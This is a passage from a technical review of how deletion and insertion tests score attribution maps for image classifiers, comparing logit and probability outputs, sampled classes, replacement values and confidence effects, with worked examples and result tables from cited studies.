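| 1, 3, 2 (probability map) | 10, 6, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 0.876, 0.245, 0.245, 0.333 | 0.365 |
| Average of all six orders | | 5.00 | | 0.598 |

A lower area is better, and each map gives the lowest area of all six orders for the output it explains. When the test scores the probability, however, the logit map is barely better than a random order, because removing feature 3 first leaves every probability unchanged. A researcher who saw only that area, 0.575, might conclude that the map was almost worthless.

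Because of shift invariance, logit scores can also change when the probabilities don't. Subtracting $5x_3$ from every logit changes no probability, but the logit areas for the same two orders become 2.83 and 1.50, so the order 1, 3, 2 now ranks first under both scores. The logit score can therefore rank the same two orders differently for two networks that always make identical predictions.

Researchers disagree about which output to score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, score the logit because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. They divide each logit by its value for the intact image, but this does not keep the areas under the curves between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best method averaged −0.899 for deletion and 1.514 for insertion. The division would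 cause more trouble for a sampled class, because its starting logit may be negative, which turns the curve upside down, or close to zero, which greatly inflates it.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) scores the probability, by default that of the predicted class. It also trains a network to produce maps that directly minimise the deletion area and maximise the insertion area. Sorting the pixels would block the gradients, so the training uses a smooth approximation of sorting. Maps made this way have a built-in advantage over maps of logits when the test scores probabilities. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with using completeness as a metric, since methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically.

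The test procedure can also favour maps that were built in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues build their maps by moving step by step between the image and a blank one, changing the pixels that matter most according to the gradient. Moving only from the image to the blank did better on the deletion test than moving only in the other direction, with an area of 0.108 compared with 0.199, but worse on the insertion test, with 0.659 compared with 1.330.

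A mismatch does not always reverse the result, though. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) introduced BackX, a test that starts from an image containing a backdoor trigger. It replaces the highest-scored pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image, then measures how much the output for the trigger's target class falls and the output for the true class recovers. The study compared maps of logits with maps of probabilities for nine attribution methods, scoring each kind of map by both quantities.

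Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with logits. Within each dataset, the better choice for each method was the same whether the test scored logits or probabilities. One likely reason is that removing a trigger changes both sharply. In the earlier four-feature example, removing the trigger lowers the truck logit from 15 to 5 and the truck probability from 0.992 to 0.006. The two scores are more likely to give different results when no single feature decides the prediction.

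### A class that starts near zero

In the worked classifier, the probability of "truck" starts at 0.006. Features 1 and 2 support the rival classes, so removing either makes "truck" more likely. The best possible deletion curve comes from removing the features in the order 3, 2, 1, which gives 0.006, 0.006, 0.017, 0.333. Because the probability starts at its lowest value, the best map is the one that delays its rise longest.

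The probability of "dog" starts at 0.119, so it can fall a little. When the features are removed in the order 2, 3, 1, it drops to 0.047, stays there, and then rises to 0.333. Removing feature 2 lowers it because that feature favours "dog" over "cat", and removing feature 1 raises it again.

Both curves end at one third because the example has only three classes. If a network with 1,000 classes assigned equal probability to every class for a blank image, its curves would end at 0.001, so the whole curve for a sampled class could stay close to zero.

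The next table gives the areas for "cat" and "dog", always scoring the class that the map explains.

| Order of removal from | Area scored by logit | Area scored by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit map | 3.67 | 0.575 |
| Cat probability map | 4.00 | 0.365 |
| Average of all orders, cat | 5.00 | 0.598 |
| Dog logit map | 2.67 | 0.130 |
| Dog probability map | 3.67 | 0.106 |
| Average of all orders, dog | 4.00 | 0.284 |

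Suppose an experimenter compares the cat logit map with the dog probability map and scores both by probability. The areas are 0.575 and 0.106, a gap of 0.469. About two thirds of that gap, 0.315, is the difference between the two classes' averages over all deletion orders, which arises because "dog" is less likely than "cat". Only the remaining 0.154 can reflect the maps, so the areas exaggerate the dog map's advantage.

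Discarding signs is especially harmful for an unlikely class. The absolute probability map ranks the features 1, 2, 3 for both "cat" and "truck". For "cat", this order gives an area of 0.394, the second best of the six possible orders. For "truck", it gives 0.198, the worst of the six, compared with 0.064 for the best order.

### True and other classes in a vision transformer

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) ran deletion and insertion tests on both the predicted class and other classes in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches (196 in this study) and combines information from all of them. They fine-tuned this classifier to cope with missing patches, then trained a second network, ViT Shapley, to estimate how much each patch contributed to the probability of every class.

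The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It measured the probability of the class being explained, first for the true class and then for each of the other nine. The average over those nine is the expected result for one drawn at random. The true class's probability averaged 0.951 even while patches were removed in random order, so it was usually also the predicted class.

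The table also includes what the paper calls faithfulness, the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of patches and the fall in probability when those patches are removed.

| Method | True class: insertion | True class: deletion | True class: correlation | Other classes: insertion | Other classes: deletion | Other classes: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.093 | 0.001 | 0.672 |
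| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.681 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.017 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.004 | 0.022 | −0.680 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.403 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.294 |
| Gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.703 | 0.006 | 0.020 | −0.682 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.703 | 0.006 | 0.006 | −0.683 |
| VarGrad | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.700 | 0.006 | 0.006 | −0.680 |
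| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.680 | 0.021 | 0.005 | −0.672 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.694 | – | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.704 | – | – | – |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.005 | 0.005 | – |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad measures how much those gradients vary. Leave-one-out scores each patch by how much the probability changes when only that patch is missing. The two attention methods make one map for all classes, so they have no results for the other classes.

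LRP and the plain gradient did well on deletion for the true class but did worst on the other classes, where their areas were about four times the random one. Covert, Kim and Lee explain that most rival methods produced similar maps for different classes. If a map highlights the evidence for the true class regardless of which class it is meant to explain, deleting that evidence makes the other classes more likely, so a map that identifies this evidence well will score poorly on those classes.

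The treatment of signs probably contributed. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps used absolute values, and VarGrad is never negative, so these three maps, like the absolute truck map, could not mark a patch as evidence against a class.

The reversal also appeared on MURA, a set of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. On X-rays classified as abnormal, LRP's deletion area for "abnormal" was 0.551, below the 0.847 for random orders. On X-rays classified as normal, its area for "abnormal" was 0.200, above the 0.170 for random orders. ViT Shapley beat random orders in both cases, with areas of 0.307 and 0.039.

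The negative correlations make some competing methods look worse than they are. RISE's scores cannot be negative, so the total attribution grows with the number of patches removed. Removing more patches also tends to make an unlikely class more probable, so the correlation can be strongly negative even if the map ranks the patches well. RISE's correlation was −0.681, although it had the best insertion and deletion results of the competing methods. For the true class, the same effect raises the correlation, which may be why attention rollout reached 0.704 without distinguishing between classes.

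A test that scores only the predicted class may not lower the score of a method that ignores the class. Last-layer attention, which ignores the class, beat every method except ViT Shapley and LRP on deletion for the true class. Making maps class-specific can still help. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that class-specific versions of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout outperformed versions that ignored the class, but there was little difference for GMAR.

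### Why matching the outputs is not enough

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that when a test scores the change in probability, a method that directly measures the effect of zeroing each feature should be the theoretical upper bound. The leave-one-out results are evidence against this. Leave-one-out measures that kind of effect, but its deletion area for the true class was 0.917, worse than ViT Shapley's 0.691. Removing a single patch may barely change the probability while the other 195 are present, but change it a lot once several others are gone. Shapley values take such combinations into account.

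Leave-one-out and RISE also had a small handicap, because they blacked out patches when making their maps, while the test used the fine-tuned classifier and hid patches from its attention mechanism. ViT Shapley learned from the same classifier and removal method that the test used, which may explain some of its lead.

Covert, Kim and Lee ran most of the gradient methods through Captum, so those methods may have explained logits. If so, they scored lower partly because the tests measured probability. Their low scores therefore do not show that gradients are unsuitable for explaining other classes.

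### Insertion, random orders and log-odds

For the other classes, deletion could expose maps that highlighted the wrong class but could barely distinguish between the better maps. On ImageNette, a random order already scored 0.005, and the best possible score was zero. When Covert, Kim and Lee ran the slower KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 images, insertion for the other classes rose to 0.158, compared with 0.093 for ViT Shapley, but deletion remained at 0.001. On photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, ViT Shapley, RISE and leave-one-out all had a deletion area of 0.001, although their insertion areas were 0.052, 0.032 and 0.018.

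Insertion gives the probability more room to change than deletion does, because the right features can raise an unlikely class well above its starting probability. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the highest-ranked features first is equivalent to deleting the lowest-ranked first, provided the replacement value is the same, so insertion tests a different part of the ranking. For a sampled class, the lowest-ranked features are often the evidence for the predicted class. A map can therefore do well on insertion by ranking the main object last, even if it gives little information about which features support the sampled class.

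*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers the deletion test to the insertion test. In its results, RISE excelled at insertion, while the paper's own method, HSIC, led on deletion. Dividing the image into a finer grid improved HSIC's deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. Switching tests can therefore change which method scores best for reasons unrelated to the class being explained.

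*READ* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. If both tests use the same replacement value, random orders have the same expected area in each, so the difference is about zero for every class. Likely and unlikely classes therefore share a zero point but not a scale. On ImageNette, the difference for ViT Shapley was 0.294 for the true class and 0.092 for the others. For LRP it was 0.188 and −0.018, which ranked second for the true class and last for the others.

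*EvalAttAI* (2023) instead normalises each test against maps of random noise. For a sampled class, the random maps have to be tested on the same class and image, because the expected area depends on both. *READ* includes a second control that favours the centre of the image. Since photographers usually put their subject there, this control may do better than random orders for the predicted class but worse for a sampled class.

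Scoring the log-odds instead of the probability removes the floor at zero. The best curve for "truck" becomes −5.13, −5.13, −4.05, −0.69. Removing feature 2 accounts for about a quarter of the rise in log-odds, but only 3% of the rise in probability. The curve still cannot fall, because no feature in the example supports "truck" over its rivals. But in a real image, if a feature doubled a class's probability from one in two million to one in a million, removing it would clearly lower the curve.

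However, log-odds give tiny probabilities a lot of influence. A change from one in a billion to one in 100 million counts as much as a change from 1% to about 9%. A few images with extremely low probabilities can dominate the average area. Reporting the median as well would help reveal this.

### Small changes to many pixels

Wang and Wang tested contrastive maps in two ways. The first test changed pixels slightly instead of deleting them. Each step increased every pixel with a positive score and decreased every pixel with a negative one, regardless of the size of the score. They ran this test for one, two or ten steps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks.

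The experiment compared the gradient of the class's logit with the plain-average, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts. The weighted contrast, which amounts to explaining the probability, raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not match changes in the probability or the accuracy.

The result follows largely from the mathematics. If the limit on each pixel's change is small enough, the most effective way to raise an output is to follow the signs of its gradient. In the worked classifier, changing each feature by 0.1 according to the cat logit's gradient raises the logit by 1.0 and the probability by 0.021. Following the probability's gradient instead raises the logit by 0.3 and the probability by 0.037.

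Eriksson and colleagues object to both experiments because maps of the probability should be expected to do better when the test scores the probability. Accuracy is a somewhat more independent check because no map explains it directly. But a prediction depends on differences between logits, so accuracy also favours the contrastive maps.

When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found two errors in its description. Wang and Wang had reported limiting each pixel's change to 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, but confirmed that they had used 0.003. The printed formula for enforcing the limit was also wrong and would not have restricted the change, although the step sizes kept the total within the limit.

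The reproduction supported the original finding. The weighted contrast and the contrast with the strongest rival raised probability and accuracy, while the logit gradient and the contrast with the plain average raised the logit. The exact numbers differed, probably because Eriksson and colleagues used newer versions of the trained networks.

### Keeping only the evidence for or against a class

The second experiment is closer to a deletion test. Wang and Wang kept only the regions with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and replaced the rest with a blur, zeros or the mean colour. They used VGG-16 networks fine-tuned on five datasets of similar classes, such as bird species and car models. They included only images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1.

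The scored output was the relative probability of the top two classes, which for the predicted class is

$$\bar p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

This probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Its log-odds equal that difference, so this experiment comes closest of any here to scoring the log-odds.

The table gives the average relative probabilities for Grad-CAM on the bird photographs, with blurring as the replacement. "Original" means Wang and Wang's experiment, and "repeat" means the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues.

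| Regions kept | Predicted class, original | Runner-up, original | Predicted class, repeat | Runner-up, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.712 | 0.288 |
| Positive in the logit map | 0.752 | 0.406 | 0.747 | 0.461 |
| Positive in the probability map | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.858 | 0.759 |
| Negative in the logit map | 0.440 | 0.418 | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Negative in the probability map | 0.248 | 0.137 | 0.271 | 0.199 |

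Keeping only the evidence against the runner-up class should make that class less likely. Its relative probability fell from 0.290 to 0.137 with the probability map but rose to 0.418 with the logit map. The probability maps also did better on the other four datasets, with all three replacements, and with Linear Approximation, which multiplies activations by their gradients cell by cell.

Eriksson and colleagues altered the same number of pixels for both maps, because one map might have larger negative areas and more of the image would then be blurred. The advantage remained. It also appeared with XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients by the activations.

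These results show the effect of switching from the logit to the probability separately for each of the top two classes, and the switch mattered more for the runner-up than for the predicted class. When the test kept the positive regions, switching raised the original result by 0.093 for the predicted class and by 0.370 for the runner-up. The runner-up had more room to rise, but its increase is still larger when the averages are converted to log-odds, at 1.6 compared with 0.6 in the original and 1.3 compared with 0.7 in the reproduction.

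This may not apply to a sampled class, which usually has a probability far below 0.1. The relative probability also favours contrastive maps because it, too, contrasts two classes.

Eriksson and colleagues also tested images where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1. The predicted class's relative probability started at 0.985. Keeping only the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map. Keeping only the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. The scores for the positive regions may be close because the two maps highlight much the same supporting evidence when the network is confident, but a score that starts at 0.985 also has almost no room to rise.

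Eriksson and colleagues evaluated their extension to vision transformers only by looking at the maps for a few examples, without a blurring test. Most Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. In a photograph of food, it highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for another, and explaining the probability made the distinction sharper.

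### A design that would separate the effects

None of the studies described here tests every combination of explained quantity (logit or probability) and class (predicted or sampled) while also varying the scored output. Wang and Wang explain both quantities for each class they test, but they use only the top two classes and a contrastive score. BackX tests each explained quantity with each scored quantity but always explains the backdoor's target class. Covert, Kim and Lee vary the class but don't compare a method's logit maps with its probability maps.

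A full test could work as follows:

1. Choose one network, one attribution method and a set of images. For each image, draw the sampled class before making any maps.
2. Make four maps of each image: the logit and the probability for both the predicted class and the sampled class. Keep the signs in all four.
3. Delete features in the order given by each map, with the same replacement value and number of steps. After each step, record the logit, probability and log-odds of both classes.
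4. Repeat the deletions with many random orders for each image.
5. Subtract each map's area from the average random area for the same image, class and scored output.

Recording every score takes almost no extra computation, because each run of the classifier already produces all the logits. An evaluator can then use the same altered images to check whether a result depends on which output is scored.

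$A_{q,c}$ is the improvement over random deletion orders when the map explains quantity $q$ for class $c$, measured on one scored output. For each class, the effect of switching from logit to probability is $A_{\text{prob},c} - A_{\text{logit},c}$. Subtracting the predicted class's effect from the sampled class's shows whether the choice between logit and probability matters more for one class than for the other.

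In the worked example, with "dog" as the sampled class and probability as the score, switching to the probability map improves the area by 0.210 for "cat" and 0.024 for "dog". With the logit as the score, the same switch worsens the area by 0.33 for "cat" and 1.00 for "dog". Even with complete data, which map does better depends on the scored output, so a study would have to report results for each score separately.

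The design also needs a control for maps that only reverse the evidence for the predicted class. Reversing the order of the cat probability map gives 2, 3, 1, which is the best order for "dog". For "truck", the reversed order has an area of 0.068, close to the best possible 0.064. A sampled class's map can therefore score almost perfectly without containing any information specific to that class. To rule this out, the test should compare the map's area with the areas for the reversed predicted-class map and for random orders.

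## What makes a deletion score unreliable, and for which output

A deletion score depends on more than the map, even when the test scores the same output that the map explains. Removing features produces images unlike those in the training data, the replacement value can itself look like evidence for some class, and the deletion curve starts at the model's score for the intact image. Researchers have measured these effects almost entirely on the predicted or true class. Most conclusions about a sampled class are inferred from how softmax works.

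### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on whole photographs may respond to the holes in an altered image as well as to what remains. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first.

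This can make a deletion test useless for comparing maps. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet-50. The predictions changed about as fast when they chose patches using LIME maps of a second copy of the network, LIME maps of a vision transformer, or random maps. A vision transformer can leave missing patches out of its input instead of processing black squares, and on that network its own maps clearly did best. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also reduced the bias.

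These experiments tracked which class ranked first, which depends on the differences between logits. They are therefore directly relevant to probabilities, but they do not show whether the original class's logit fell or the "maze" logit rose. The worked classifier shows why that matters. Suppose removing any feature has a side effect. The table gives the deletion area averaged over all six removal orders.

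| Side effect of each removal | Cat logit | Cat probability | Dog probability | Truck probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.598 | 0.284 | 0.118 |
| Every logit falls by 1 | 3.50 | 0.598 | 0.284 | 0.118 |
| The truck logit rises by 2 | 5.00 | 0.412 | 0.102 | 0.486 |

A deletion can shift all the logits by the same amount, which distorts only the logit score. It can also raise the logit of one particular class, here "truck" in the role of "maze", which distorts every probability but not the cat logit.

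Subtracting the area for random orders fully corrects the logit score in this example. The cat logit map beats the random average by 1.33 in all three rows. The subtraction only partly corrects the probability scores. In the last row, the cat probability map's advantage over random orders falls from 0.233 to 0.200. The maps for the sampled classes change more, with the dog map's advantage falling from 0.178 to 0.060 and the truck map's rising from 0.054 to 0.143.

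For a real network, the result for a sampled class may therefore depend heavily on which class is drawn. If 299 of 300 sampled classes had a deletion area of 0.001 and the other, a class like "maze", had an area of 0.3, that one class would account for half of the average.

A similar problem can occur in medical images with far fewer classes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a model that shifts towards "healthy" when unimportant regions are removed, even though the tumour is still visible. If "tumour" and "healthy" were the only classes, any map for "tumour" would score too well on a deletion test and any map for "healthy" would score too badly, whatever regions the maps highlighted.

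Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, separated this effect from feature importance by deleting patches at random. They deleted the same share of pixels each time but varied the patch size from 32 by 32 pixels down to single pixels. The probability fell faster with smaller patches. Because the patches were chosen at random, most of the difference must come from how unfamiliar the images looked.

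Wang and Wang also searched for the deletion order with the best score. With small patches, the best orders became noisy, which suggests that damaging the image improved the score, as did removing evidence. They recommend deleting large patches, and either removing the lowest-ranked ones first or combining both directions.

### Replacement values

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It repeated the deletion test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including zeros, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement. The paper defines the deletion score using the logit, so this is direct evidence that a ranking based on logits depends on the replacement.

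The problem arises even in a linear model. If removal sets a feature to zero, the logit falls by the feature's weight times its value, so the best removal order ranks features by input times gradient. If removal adds random noise instead, the effect depends on the feature's weight but not its original value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient then gives the best order.

However, their proof has a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it raises the logit by half the feature's weight on average, and the best order starts with the lowest weight. For the cat logit of the worked classifier, that order is 2, 1, 3, the reverse of the best order for zeros. Correcting the error strengthens their broader point.

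When the deleted patches are large, the ranking of explanation methods depends less on what replaces the deleted pixels. Wang and Wang divided each image into 49 patches, computed the deletion score from the probability, and compared three replacements: zeros, the mean colour and a blur. On ResNet-18, the eight existing methods ranked in the same order under all three. On AlexNet, Information Bottleneck Attribution ranked first with one replacement and fifth with the other two. Wang and Wang tested fewer kinds of replacement than Picard and colleagues, so other choices could still change the order on ResNet-18.

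A replacement should remove the information in a region without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that common replacements that do better on one of these aims do worse on the other. Filling the gap with realistic background does not solve this. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a program that fills in the missing background will restore that snow.

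Their alternative is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It removed more information than other replacements that looked equally familiar to the network. Even with this image, the last layer's bias terms can still favour some classes.

A black image isn't neutral. In *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) gave one to VGG19, which has 1,000 classes. Equal probabilities would be 0.001 each, but "matchstick" got 0.076 and "nematode" 0.057, while the lowest probability was about 0.00001.

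These numbers come from the network, but their effect on deletion is an inference. If the predicted class starts near 1, the area under its curve is almost the same whether the curve ends at 0.076 or 0.00001. But for a sampled class that starts at one in a million, the end point can determine most of the area. Log-odds avoid the floor at zero but make this bias more prominent, because the end points then range from about −11.5 to −2.5.

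Lerma and Lucas adjusted the black image slightly until the classifier gave every class a probability between 0.0001 and 0.0036. Using that image in a deletion test would make the ends of the curves more comparable, but the partly deleted images would be no more like the images the classifier was trained on.

Recent papers still use different settings. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) scores the logit and reports results for replacing deleted pixels with zeros and with a blur, because agreement between the two is more informative than either result alone. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) scores the probability, replaces deleted pixels with the mean colour and removes the least relevant pixels first. A method's deletion scores are not comparable between papers whose settings differ in these ways.

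### The model's initial confidence

A deletion curve for the predicted class's probability starts at the model's confidence in its prediction. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues measured how much this affects the result in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022). They compared five ordinary networks with versions of the same five designs trained to resist adversarial changes to their input. The resistant networks were less confident. The resistant ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.56 on correctly classified images, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary version.

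The rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion area was 0.88 across the ten networks. Across individual images, with all the networks and nine attribution methods pooled, it was 0.78. A lower area counts as better, so the less confident networks appeared to have better maps. For one photo of a pay phone, two versions of GoogLeNet produced similar heatmaps, but the less confident version scored better on deletion and the other scored better on insertion.

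Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using deletion or insertion to compare models that differ in confidence. The correlations are much less relevant when comparing two maps of the same image on the same network, because both curves start at the same value.

Halving every weight in the worked classifier changes the deletion area whether it is scored by probability or by logit, even though the cat logit map still gives the order 3, 1, 2. The cat probability falls from 0.876 to 0.690, and the area scored by probability improves from 0.575 to 0.503. The area scored by logit halves from 3.67 to 1.83, but in this simple case dividing by the starting logit would cancel that change.

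For "dog", the effect is the opposite. Its probability map keeps the order 2, 3, 1, but the area worsens from 0.106 to 0.207 because a less confident model leaves more probability for the other classes. If real networks behave similarly, low confidence makes maps of the predicted class look better and those of a sampled class look worse. Nourelahi and colleagues measured only the target class's probability, so this reversal is an inference.

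### Label leakage

A map for a chosen class gives low scores to evidence against that class, so someone who looks only at the highest-scored features will miss that evidence and think the class is more likely than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage and gives the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". A model might predict a 55% chance of readmission from the whole note, but 80% from an explanation that leaves out "denies".

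The same thing happens in the worked classifier. The cat probability map ranks features 1 and 3 highest. Keeping only those two raises the probability of "cat" from 0.876 to 0.936, because it removes feature 2, which favours "dog". The dog map ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and keeping only those raises the probability of "dog" from 0.119 to 0.665.

The dog logit falls from 8 to 7 in the second case, so a logit score would show no inflation. Leaving out features with negative weights can also inflate a logit, but not leaving out evidence that affects only rival classes. Leakage should therefore have the largest effect on a sampled class's probability, since most of the evidence in the image usually favours its rivals.

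Jethani and colleagues prove three results:

1. If a map may depend on the true label, its top features can predict that label better than all the features together. The selection itself gives away the answer.
2. If a map depends only on the input, this cannot happen on average. The input determines the predicted class, so maps for the predicted class do not leak the true label on average.
3. For particular inputs, a map for the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is.

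The second result should also hold for a class drawn at random without regard to the true label. But a deletion or insertion test would then score the sampled class rather than the true label, so the inflation in the "dog" example remains.

They tested the argument on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. They scored the maps with a second model trained on randomly masked inputs, which reduced the problem of scoring inputs unlike the training data. They added features from the highest-ranked down and measured the log-probability of the true label. When the maps explained the true label, many methods scored better with some of the features than with all of them. Errors in the second model could explain part of this improvement, but methods that cannot leak the label exceeded the full-input score by much less.

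Their remedy is to look for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. It gives a set of features $S$ the value

$$v(S) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p_c(S)},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ with all features present and $p_c(S)$ is its probability with only those in $S$. The value is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and negative otherwise. A method called SHAP-KL computes the features' Shapley values for $v$, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate them quickly.

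Jethani and colleagues compared these two methods and an earlier one, REAL-X, with maps for the predicted class. The methods that consider every class did better on average on two of the three datasets, but not on the discharge summaries. On the heart recordings, the best of them scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069, a negligible difference.

The remedy also fails in the worked classifier. SHAP-KL gives the features scores of (0.775, −0.075, 0), so features 1 and 3 still rank highest. Keeping them raises the probability of "cat" to 0.936, whereas keeping features 1 and 2 would reproduce the original probabilities exactly. Feature 2 gets a negative score because, without feature 1, it moves the model towards "dog" and away from its prediction from all three features. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their methods directly optimises their evaluation measure.

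A single map for all classes also cannot show what supports "dog" specifically. Jethani and colleagues accept that maps for one class are useful when the class stays fixed across all inputs, such as when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to inhibit a bacterium. They leave open how best to evaluate such maps, and the same question applies to maps of sampled classes.

### Comparisons with random deletion

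Random deletion shows how much of a result comes from removing pixels at all. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) used this control on a classifier that detects polyps in colonoscopy images. It replaced each map's highest-scoring 20% of pixels with a mean colour and measured the fall in the polyp logit. It also deleted an equal area at random, 20 times per image.

The table gives the mean fall in the logit for 1,000 polyp images and for the 172 of them that the classifier scored at 0.90 or more. A larger fall is better, and a negative number means the logit rose. Eigen-CAM ignores the class, while the other four maps explain the polyp logit.

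| Deletion order | High-score images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGradCAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 |

Random deletion, in the last row, produced the largest mean fall in both groups, exceeding the map's fall of 1.687. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco conclude that a fall in the logit alone does not show that a map identified relevant pixels.

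The result does not show that the maps were worse than random at identifying what mattered, because the control matched the deleted region's area but not its shape. Heatmaps tend to highlight compact regions. If the random deletions were scattered, they may have done more damage for the reason Wang and Wang found with small patches. Part of the fall might also be common to the polyp and non-polyp logits, and that part would not affect the probability.

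Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, used a better-matched control. Their classifier identifies mineral grains from two views of each grain under polarised light. They divided each view into irregular patches and deleted the same patches either in the order given by a map or at random, so both orders removed pieces of the same shapes. They measured the probability of the true class, which was also the predicted class for all 30 grains in the test.

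On average, the five attribution methods differed from random order by between −0.043 and 0.057. After correction for multiple comparisons, all 41 confidence intervals included zero. Wood and colleagues point out that this does not prove the maps equivalent to random order, because the intervals were wider than the differences the analysis was meant to detect. In 39 of 360 deletion runs, the area had the opposite sign from what was expected because the probability had risen above its starting value.

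Both studies measured the class the classifier was meant to detect, so neither shows how maps of a sampled class compare with random deletion. For any class, the random deletions used as a control should have the same replacement and patch shapes as the deletions used to test the map.

### Disagreement among faithfulness criteria

Deletion is one of several tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove this for each pair of three criteria:

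- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features disappear.
- Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only those features are present.
- Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the size of changes in the output.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight criteria by what they compare, which response they count as favourable and how they combine the results. They argue that the criteria disagree because they test different claims, not because of measurement error. A map might be taken to show that the prediction depends on certain features, or that those features are enough to produce it. The map alone doesn't settle which claim to test, so an evaluator has to justify the choice by the map's purpose.

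Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in their log-odds of default among groups of features. Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of that procedure the law and the purpose of the notice support. The reference profile plays the same role as the replacement value used when part of an image is deleted.

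The framework fixes the scored output in advance as either the logit or the probability of the predicted class. But the choice between them can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the two removal orders of the classifier in the worked example.

The choice of output also affects whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. If a logit is a sum of feature contributions and removing a feature sets its contribution to zero, the two criteria always rank sets of features the same way, because removing a set subtracts from the logit exactly what that set would add on its own.

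Probabilities offer no such guarantee when there are more than two classes. Suppose "cat" leads both "dog" and "truck" by 10, and that three features produce these leads:

| Feature | Effect on lead over dog | Effect on lead over truck |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 |
| B | +5 | +5 |
| C | −5 | +5 |

Removing A lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.50, while removing B leaves it at 0.99, so A scores higher on comprehensiveness. The probability is 0.50 with only A present and 0.99 with only B present, so B scores higher on sufficiency. The logits of a real network are not plain sums, so the two criteria can also produce different rankings when applied to logits.

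### Deletion as a response to a stated change

Deletion is defensible as a measurement of how a specific output changes when specific features are replaced in a specific way. Wang and Wang take this view when they treat the best deletion order as an explanation in itself. If this explanation highlights an area of a medical scan, a reader learns that masking the area changes the prediction. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco similarly call their result a "perturbation response" and do not treat it as proof of what caused the prediction.

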